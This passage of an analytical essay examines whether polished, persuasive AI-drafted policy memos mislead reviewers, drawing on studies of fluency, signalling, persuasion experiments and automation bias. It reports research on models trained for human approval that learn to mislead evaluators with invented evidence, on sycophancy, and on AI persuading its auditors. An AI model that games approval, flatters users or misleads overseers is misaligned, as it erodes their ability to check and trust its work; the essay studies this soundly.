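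The long explanations, however, contained more reasoning as well as more words. The extra reasoning did not help these readers, but the experiment did not test whether padding alone would have impressed them. Steyvers and colleagues cite cleaner evidence from academic peer review, where Goldberg and colleagues found in 2023 that people rated longer reviews as more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information. Peer reviews are also closer to policy memos than trivia is.

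Tone can help readers judge an answer if it reflects the model's confidence in that answer. Before the experiment, the researchers computed a probability for each answer from the model's output. These probabilities ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 or 60 per cent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers then selected the explanations whose tone matched the model's probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

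Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however, because they had little knowledge of their own to use instead of the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they accepted the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model would have been right in 39 per cent. A reviewer could likewise learn from a well-placed hedge about section 14 that the legal basis is doubtful, but she would still need a lawyer to explain the section.

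The models in this experiment are now old, and a trivia answer is very different from a recommendation to a minister. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to longer, more open-ended questions. They also did not vary how easy the wording was to read, so their results support the premise that readers trust text that sounds confident and gives long explanations, but cannot support the claim that readers trust text because it is easy to read. The evidence for that claim still comes from studies that changed the colour of the type, replaced words using a thesaurus, or changed the font, and these show smaller effects on belief or no direct effect. Premise 2 is therefore better supported if "polish" means confidence and detail than if it means clear sentences.

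### Expert judges and early machine-written briefing notes

Experienced readers of policy papers may be harder to impress. In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo (2024) tested this by having experts evaluate briefing notes, which condense evidence to help governments make decisions. People wrote some of the notes, a language model wrote others, and people edited the rest from a model's draft. Safaei and Longo concluded that the tools could not produce useful briefings on their own. The evaluators' comments suggested that machine-written notes might still usefully supplement an analyst's work, and the researchers expected the quality of such notes to rise significantly in the coming years.

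The article appeared in March 2024 and tested even older models, so its results are now dated. It is still evidence that experts do not approve a text merely because it is laid out like a briefing note. But it cannot show that they would resist a fluent note, because the early models' notes may have been both dull to read and thin in substance.

Usefulness ratings also don't test whether evaluators can find a hidden error. A current model could write a note that misreads section 14 but that experts still rate highly for its structure, relevance and prose. The *EuroExec* judges did find newer models' answers lacking, but they had far more time for each answer than a special adviser has for a submission.

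### The sample memo in clumsy prose

If the official had written the whole licensing memo as clumsily as the sentence about section 14, the reader would probably have thought less of the drafter and might have opened a source or two. Whether reviewers really check more when a draft looks rough is a separate question. The reader would be most likely to catch the invented study and the misreported survey, because they are the easiest to check. But the reader would find them through a general distrust of the drafter, since the sentence about Marrable and Oyelund would look no more suspicious than the rest.

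Readers would find the count of four firms no easier to doubt in a badly written memo. The number itself would be just as easy to read, and few people would look for a list of training runs to check it against because the memo was tiresome.

Clumsy writing would be more useful as a warning if it were confined to one passage. A drafter who has not understood a legal provision may write vaguely about it in an otherwise clear memo, which gives the reader a reason to look up the Act. The aviation passage could prompt a similar check if the drafter struggled to explain why certifying aircraft resembles licensing AI training. But if the whole memo is hard to read, the reader may be too busy working out what the comparison means to ask whether it is sound.

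Writing the memo badly would not expose the omitted option, but writing it in a less certain tone might. The memo ends with the claim that licensing "is the only option that binds developers before harm occurs". If the drafter had written "the only option I have found", the minister might have asked how hard he had looked, and somebody might then have thought of a duty to notify. Specific detail also does more than ease of reading to make the claims from the two bad sources believable. "Nine countries" and "212 developers" sound like figures from documents that somebody has read. If the drafter had written only that research and industry opinion favoured licensing, a reader would have had an obvious reason to ask for the sources, however well the sentence was written.

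## Why good writing says less about an AI memo than about a human one

When a person has written a memo, good writing is some evidence of good analysis, because an official who had not read section 14 would need both skill and time to write clearly about it. Economists call such evidence a costly signal, after Michael Spence's 1970s work on job markets. A costly signal works if sending it takes able people less effort than others, because then mostly able people find it worth sending. A language model removes the effort, which is the basis of the argument's third premise, that polish is a weak sign of soundness in AI text.

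### What polish is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader could lose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 per cent of memos are sound, meaning free of errors serious enough to change the advice. Without AI, 80 per cent of the sound memos and 20 per cent of the unsound ones are polished. The probability that a polished memo is sound is then

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90 per cent.

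Now suppose that officials have a model polish their drafts, so that 98 per cent of the sound memos and 95 per cent of the unsound ones look polished. The model neither adds nor removes errors. About 71 per cent of polished memos are now sound (0.686 / 0.971), barely more than the 70 per cent of all memos. A reviewer who keeps the old rule believes that 10 per cent of polished memos contain a serious error, when 29 per cent do.

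| Per 100 memos | Without AI | With AI polish |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 56 | 68.6 |
| Unsound and polished | 6 | 28.5 |
| Sound and unpolished | 14 | 1.4 |
| Unsound and unpolished | 24 | 1.5 |

If she approves every polished memo and rejects the rest, she lets through 6 unsound memos in 100 without AI and 28 or 29 with it. The error rate *q* is 30 per cent in both columns, so the whole increase comes from losing an easy way to sort memos. Her false belief is also likely to make her spend less time checking. But without AI, her rule rejects 14 sound memos in 100, some presumably by good analysts who write badly or in a second language. With AI, it rejects only one or two. Overall, the share of memos she decides correctly falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

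Often the reviewer will not know which drafts a model has written or edited. If half of them are such drafts, a polished memo has about a 78 per cent chance of being sound, and she has to use that figure even for a memo whose author wrote every sentence.

The figures of 98 and 95 per cent are assumptions, but there is evidence that models help weak writers most. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then received AI versions that they could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions seemed 9.5 points clearer, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unusually unsure gained 18.3 points in apparent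 confidence, while those who already sounded very sure gained only 2.6. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that confidence and detail are the kinds of polish readers respond to most, so evening these out matters more than evening out grammar would. However, nobody checked whether the paragraphs were accurate, so we don't know how often the extra information was wrong.

A model that polishes a draft may also change the draft's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that AI editing significantly altered the content and meaning of people's essays. For example, a model could change a lawyer's "I think section 14 lets you" to "section 14 lets you", removing a hedge that would have been more useful to the reviewer than a smoother sentence.

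### Cover letters and scientific papers

Freelancer.com is a website where employers advertise short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs addressed the employer's advertisement. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

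In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that after the site launched that tool in April 2023, the correlation between how well a freelancer tailored a cover letter and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52 per cent. It fell for letters written with and without the tool, because employers could not see which were which. The drop began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on freelancers' records on the site, and the correlation between those records and getting a reply rose by 22 per cent.

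So people who read a lot of AI-assisted writing can learn to discount it, which counts against the argument. But a job on the site attracts about 50 bids, and the employer usually finds out soon whether the freelancer has done the work. A minister may see only one memo on licensing in her career and never learn whether it was right. The author's record could also mislead her, because an official who earned a good reputation with his own analysis may now be signing a model's.

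It is less clear how much harm the lost signal does. Galdin and Silbert used data from before the spread of language models to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues studied the period after the launch and found no change in overall hiring or job completion, though they call this result preliminary.

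Scientific papers offer a larger but more ambiguous test. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. They estimated from each abstract whether the authors had used a language model, and scored the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Among recent papers that showed no sign of AI use, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

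The reversal found by Kusumegi and colleagues is good evidence that complex prose has lost its value as a sign of quality, but it also suggests that expert reviewers coped. The study measures merit by peer reviewers' judgement, and if complex AI prose had misled those reviewers, it should have gone on predicting acceptance. The data therefore support a milder conclusion than the paper's own, that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. Reviewers perhaps coped because they spend much longer on a paper than an adviser spends on a submission. Long words and sentences are also not the same as clarity, and Oppenheimer's students thought less of authors who used long words. The data end in June 2024, and the method probably misses authors who edited the model's text heavily.

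### Training for approval

Because polished writing takes a model little effort, polish would be a weaker sign of quality even if the model's errors were random. Training can weaken it further by favouring the errors that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until it scores well on the predictions. Training discourages errors that raters notice, but a wrong answer that looks right to them scores as well as a right one. This can happen without anyone intending it, unlike when researchers train a model specifically to persuade.

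*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect in two small models that are now long out of date. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once on people's ratings of such arguments and once on general ratings of chatbots. The other model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program.

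Training raised approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the ratings used, and approval of the programs by 14.3 points, but it barely changed their correctness. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, trained on ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
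| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were as diligent after the model's training as before it. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing, but the programs were harder to read, so the students fell back on simple tests that the faulty programs passed. Training for approval therefore produces whatever gets past the people checking, which is not always polished work. If reviewers of memos reliably opened every footnote but never rebuilt an argument, this kind of training could favour memos with real sources and bad inferences.

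*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines small Llama models that Liang and others had earlier trained to satisfy users of a virtual shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the model has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it lacks it, or no information either way. Before training, one of the models claimed that the feature was present in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information and 11.8 per cent of cases where the feature was missing. After training, the figures were 84.5 and 67.9 per cent. The three situations were equally common, so the model's claims that a product had the feature were true about 73 per cent of the time before training and 39 per cent afterwards. These claims lost value as evidence in the same way as polish does in the Bayes example. The researchers also estimated the model's own probabilities,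 and concluded that training had mostly not confused it about the facts but had made its claims depend on them less.

Evidence from larger commercial models is less direct. Röttger and colleagues tested 2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and found that all three changed how readers saw the writers in the same direction on nearly every measure. They think training on human ratings is the most likely cause. When they selected AI drafts that did not make writers' opinions seem more extreme, the distortion fell by about half, but the drafts also sounded less confident, and writers preferred the AI version to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent. Developers who want satisfied users therefore have a reason to keep the confident tone. None of these newer studies repeats Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison on a leading commercial model, so it is unknown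 how much ordinary training now hides errors from reviewers.

### Agreement with the reader

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. *Poli-Bias* (2026) defines political sycophancy as a shift in a model's analysis towards the user's stated political identity while the facts and the task stay the same. The facts and the task must stay the same because the user may be right. For the same reason, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that the model should have corrected.

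*Framing the Narrative* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic, including on political questions where the user was said to be liberal or conservative. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested a task closer to policy drafting. Models explained a policy that the American government could adopt on each of ten topics, and users said how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Context from earlier conversations often increased sycophancy. An official who has spent a week using a model to draft speeches for a minister who favours licensing may therefore get a memo that leans towards licensing without asking for one, and the minister won't see the earlier conversations.

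A slanted memo may still leave its reader better informed. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on various decisions, some about public policy, and let some of them discuss the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This slant was typical of the 54 other models to which they sent standard questions, and they saw no clear sign that newer models were worse. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and their accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

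The likely reason is that the chatbot's advice contained enough that was new to its users to outweigh the slant. A memo with eight reasons for licensing and five against is about as lopsided, and could still contain five points the minister had not considered. But when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank. People in the experiment could also ask the chatbot their own questions, whereas a minister reading a finished memo sees only the options it includes. If the drafter knows that she wants licensing and the model has that information too, the memo may omit options such as the duty to notify.

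### Choosing the best-looking of ten drafts

An official who can generate one memo in a minute can generate ten and send the minister the best. If he judges by appearance, he will overrate the memo he chooses. Suppose that appearance and quality both follow a normal distribution. The best-looking of ten drafts is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in appearance. If appearance and quality correlate at 0.5, its expected quality is 0.5 × 1.54, or 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by appearance has helped, but only half as much as it seems. With a hundred drafts, the best-looking one is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in appearance but only 1.25 in quality. The gap grows with the number of drafts, and the minister, who sees only the chosen one, does not know how many there were.

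The official could ask another model to rank the drafts, but that may not help much. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested automated measures of academic peer review quality and found that many of them don't fully separate a review's substance from its presentation.

Two Stanford University studies compared how good proposals looked with what happened when people tried them. In the first, 79 expert reviewers scored ideas for language model research, some written by 49 human researchers and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system had generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

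In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within the topics each researcher had chosen. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores are out of 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
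|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower afterwards. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant if each idea counts once, so the studies show that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse.

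Reviewers in the first study often assumed that a proposed method would work, while those in the second could see whether it had. The second group also noticed missing comparisons and high costs that the first had hardly mentioned. Some AI proposals had problems like those in the sample memo. One relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that turned out not to exist. Another included an evaluation by native speakers, which excited a reviewer, but the researcher who carried out the proposal replaced it with an automatic one. Researchers replaced human evaluations in six AI ideas this way, but the result holds without those ideas. Part of the fall may have come from selecting the top AI ideas from a large field, though the study did not test this.

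Si and colleagues also report that the correlation between first and final scores for overall quality was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones, well below the 0.5 assumed above. With so few ideas these figures are very uncertain, and the true correlation for human ideas could be above 0.5. Still, experts who read a proposal predicted its results poorly, even when a person had written it. The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and the model that produced the AI ones is now old. But a policy memo is also a proposal, and in most cases nobody will spend 103 hours testing it before the minister decides.

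### If better models are also more accurate

Polish might stay informative if the models that write best also reason best, but better reasoning alone would not make it so. In the Bayes example, if models improved until 90 per cent of AI-assisted memos were sound, and still polished 98 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the rest, a polished memo would again have a 90 per cent chance of being sound. The reviewer's old belief would be right, but only by coincidence. Polish would still tell her almost nothing about which memos were unsound, so she would be no better at deciding where to look.

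Polish can help reviewers judge whether a memo is sound only if sound memos read better than unsound ones. They might, if some officials use strong models and others use weak ones, because a clumsy draft would then suggest a weak model. Better writing can also remove a misleading signal. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing software older than today's language models helped freelancers get more work without leaving employers less satisfied. This suggests that employers had been overlooking some able people because their applications were clumsily written.

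Training can also restore the link between good writing and accuracy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct rather than seeming correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The shop model in Liang and colleagues' study still had usable information about what was true, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers judged answers better when the tone matched the model's own probability of being correct.

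Developers can reward correctness only when someone knows the correct answer. They can check automatically whether a cited study exists, so training could make invented sources like Marrable and Oyelund rare. It is much harder to score whether a memo on licensing has overlooked a better option or drawn a bad comparison with aviation. On those points developers will probably keep relying on human approval, so a confident paragraph is likely to remain weak evidence of good reasoning.

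## Experiments on how far language models persuade people

A reader who ignores polish can still be persuaded by the argument itself. The fourth premise is that AI-written arguments change what readers believe and choose. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people, mostly with political questions, and have repeatedly found that it holds for the public. They know much less about whether it holds for reviewers, and whether false arguments persuade as well as true ones.

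### What a shift of a few points means

In a typical experiment, people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read or discuss an argument for it, and then rate it again. A control group gives the same two ratings but reads or discusses something unrelated in between, such as the history of skiing. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for their first ratings. Researchers need the control group because some people's ratings change even without an argument, perhaps because the first rating made them think.

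An average effect of 6 points could mean that everyone moved by 6 points or that a tenth of people moved by 60, so it is not the percentage of people who changed sides. A shift changes a reviewer's decision only if it moves her past the point at which she would approve the memo. If reviewers approve the licensing memo when their support for licensing is above 50, and their initial support is spread evenly from 0 to 100, an argument that adds 6 points to everyone's support changes the decisions of the 6 per cent who started between 44 and 50. More decisions would change if most reviewers were undecided, and hardly any would if most had already made up their minds.

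### Short written messages

The experiments closest to reading a policy memo are those in which people read a message and could not reply. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three of these with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote messages of roughly 200 words, which raised support for a ban on smoking in public places by 3.62 points and for a ban on assault weapons by 1.81 points. In the third experiment, messages about a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration raised support by an average of 3.15 points.

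Messages by members of the public were about as persuasive, at 3.36 points for the smoking ban and 2.35 for the weapons ban. The people writing about smoking were competing for a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. Readers rated the authors of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less angry. When asked who had written the messages on weapons, 94 per cent of those who had read an AI message thought a person had written it.

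In another version of the experiment, people each read five AI messages and chose the one they expected to be most persuasive. The chosen messages raised support for the smoking ban by 5.04 points. Across both policies, they raised support by 0.94 points more than unselected AI messages did, a difference just short of statistical significance. An official who generates several drafts and sends the minister the most convincing one does much the same thing.

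Later models have had larger effects. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported that 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved British adults by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Because the country and issues were different, comparing these results with the American ones gives only a rough guide to progress.

Conversations with the same two models moved people by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The lower figures for written messages are the relevant ones for most memos. However, a reviewer who asks a model to explain or defend a memo is having a conversation with it, and may be easier to persuade.

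### What makes a model more persuasive

The written messages were a small part of the 2025 work. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much various changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
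|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal targeting increased persuasion the least, although it is many people's main fear. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as framing a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

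The changes that increased persuasion most also increased the number of checkable claims in the conversation, which the researchers call information density. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions in the study.

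An automatic fact-checker with web access rated 81 per cent of all the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as the most persuasive models made more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

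The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. The average shift in opinion would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points, and the number of checkable claims per conversation from 5.6 to 22.5. The share of inaccurate claims would rise from 16 to 30 per cent, so a participant would see almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. Telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But after adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion.

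Asking a model to concentrate on facts and evidence is a sensible way to request a good memo, but it is close to the instruction that lowered accuracy in these experiments. A careful official could therefore end up with a persuasive but inaccurate memo without wanting to mislead anyone. Models that look up sources as they write may do better than the ones tested. The accuracy figures also leave out reasoning errors like the one in the sample memo's aviation passage.

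### Debaters and canvassers

Most earlier studies had compared models with ordinary members of the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with much stronger opponents, expert humans. Several researchers worked on both this paper and the first, so it is not an independent check on the first paper's findings. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies, and the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were again instructed to provide information.

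| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them. The researchers also counted how many people changed sides, which is closer to a reviewer's decision than an average shift. Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

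The researchers then tried to close the gap by having 43 of the debaters spend eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Limiting the AI to human speed and length worked better. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points.

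A fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away a few pence is a much smaller decision than signing a licensing order, but the result shows that persuasion affected what people did as well as how they answered on a rating scale.

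When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect memo review, because a minister may sign the order within a week.

### More claims than a reviewer can check

The tie at human speed suggests that the AI won by saying more rather than by arguing better. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. However, the limits reduced the AI's speed, output length and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that claims mattered more than words in a statistical model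 that included both.

It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular reader. Readers may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, padding a memo with minor facts, like polishing its prose, would make it more convincing without strengthening its case.

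The AI's speed matters less in a written memo than in a live conversation, because a human official has days or weeks to collect facts and the reviewer can read at her own pace. But an official working without a model normally has to find each fact before including it, while one using a model can add 20 claims he has never looked up.

The sample memo has about a dozen checkable claims in fewer than 200 words. If one of them is false and would change the advice, a reviewer with time to check five at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding it. If the memo had 37 claims, her chance would be 14 per cent. The longer memo is also more likely to contain a false claim. If each claim had an independent 5 per cent chance of being false, 46 per cent of memos with 12 claims would contain at least one false claim, compared with 85 per cent of memos with 37.

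A good reviewer would start with the claims on which the recommendation depends, such as the reading of section 14, rather than choosing claims at random. She might never need to check how many developers answered the survey. But she would have to work out which claims mattered, and her impression of the memo might not help her find the false ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

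### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Quiz questions have correct answers, so they are a better test than political opinions of whether people can be argued into a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to quiz questions with two options. Some people answered alone. Others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Participants knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

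| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

People accepted Claude's answer far more often when it was right, but this does not by itself show that they could tell good arguments from bad ones, because they were already likely to choose the right answer when they worked alone. Claude's arguments roughly doubled the odds that people chose the answer it was promoting, from 2.4 to 4.7 for right answers and from 0.42 to 0.81 for wrong ones. Participants seem to have resisted the wrong answers mainly because they often knew the right one, rather than because the arguments for the wrong answers were weaker. In a second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, accuracy fell from 75.3 per cent to 57.8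 per cent when the model argued for the wrong answer.

The two research teams disagree about the role of a confident tone. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to words such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 experiments, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for tone did not reduce the AI's lead. Information density is therefore the better-supported explanation, at least for political arguments.

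Persuasiveness is not a defect in itself. Suppose a minister reads that licensing would cover eleven firms rather than four, and changes her mind because the unit would need more staff than she can afford. The memo has persuaded her as it should. If four in five memos are right and the minister responds as the quiz takers did to Claude, she will reach the right answer about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent on her own. But when a memo is wrong, she will be right only 55 per cent of the time, so persuasive memos would improve her decisions overall while making her more likely to accept the wrong ones.

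Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. Some of the models they tested made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A department that switched from human drafting to one of the accurate models might get memos that were both more persuasive and more reliable.

Catching a model in an error seems to make people warier. In the quiz, some participants stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards they accepted its answers 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. In the same situation, acceptance of human persuaders' answers barely fell. A reviewer who discovers that Marrable and Oyelund do not exist may likewise start to doubt the rest of the memo.

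### From survey participants to reviewers

In these experiments, the researchers measured whether members of the public agreed with an argument, not whether they noticed an error in it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that AI systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them, but they did not test auditors or officials.

Reviewers usually know more about the subject than survey participants do, which probably makes them harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This evidence is indirect, because a lead over human persuaders does not show how far the AI moved each group. It also suggests that knowledge protects people only partly.

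More time would also help, but many reviewers do not have it. The special adviser who received 30 to 50 submissions a day would have had 15 minutes for each if he had spent ten hours on 40. Participants in the 2026 experiments typically spent 14 minutes on a single issue.

The effect of accountability is harder to assess. The quiz takers were misled even though they lost money for wrong answers, but losing a few pence is very different from a court striking down a policy that a named official approved. They were also not allowed to search the web, so the quiz is poor evidence of whether reviewers would miss errors they could catch by looking up a fact. It may be better evidence about reasoning errors, since a web search can't settle whether certifying airliners is a good model for licensing AI training.

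Reviewers often know that a model helped to write a memo, whereas most of these participants did not know whether they were dealing with one. Knowing this may not make reviewers more sceptical. In experiments described by Stanford University (2025), people were more receptive to the same message opposing their position on a policy when they believed that an AI had written it.

The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade, while an official might ask for a balanced analysis. A memo written to that request would probably be less one-sided and might persuade less. But officials also ask for the strongest case for a decision the minister has already taken, which is very close to what the researchers asked for.

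It is also unclear whether reviewers are easier to persuade when they already like the recommendation. Bai and colleagues found that AI messages had more effect on people who already supported the policy, but in the 2025 conversations opponents changed their views more than the average participant, perhaps because they had more room to. This may not matter much for review, because someone who agrees with a memo does not need persuading.

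A reviewer can also approve a memo without being persuaded. The experiments measure how far an argument moves people towards a policy, but a memo passes review if nobody finds a reason to stop it. A finance official with no opinion on licensing may approve the sample memo because 15 staff sounds affordable, without becoming any more supportive of licensing.

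## Whether officials defer to automated advice

A finance official may approve the sample memo simply because she trusts the tool that drafted it. The argument's fifth premise is that officials give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. Researchers have looked for this bias in police officers, army cadets and the public, and several of their results count against the premise.

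### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias takes two forms. People make an error of commission when they act on a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning.

The sample memo could lead to either kind of error. A minister who signs the licensing order because the memo says section 14 allows it has acted on wrong advice. If the department also runs its drafts through a tool that marks doubtful references, the tool will leave the developer survey unmarked, because the survey exists. An official who takes this to mean that the reference is fine will not open the survey, and so will not learn that the memo misreports it. Similarly, a reviewer who assumes that a model would have listed any serious alternative has no reason to look for the option the memo omits, the duty to notify.

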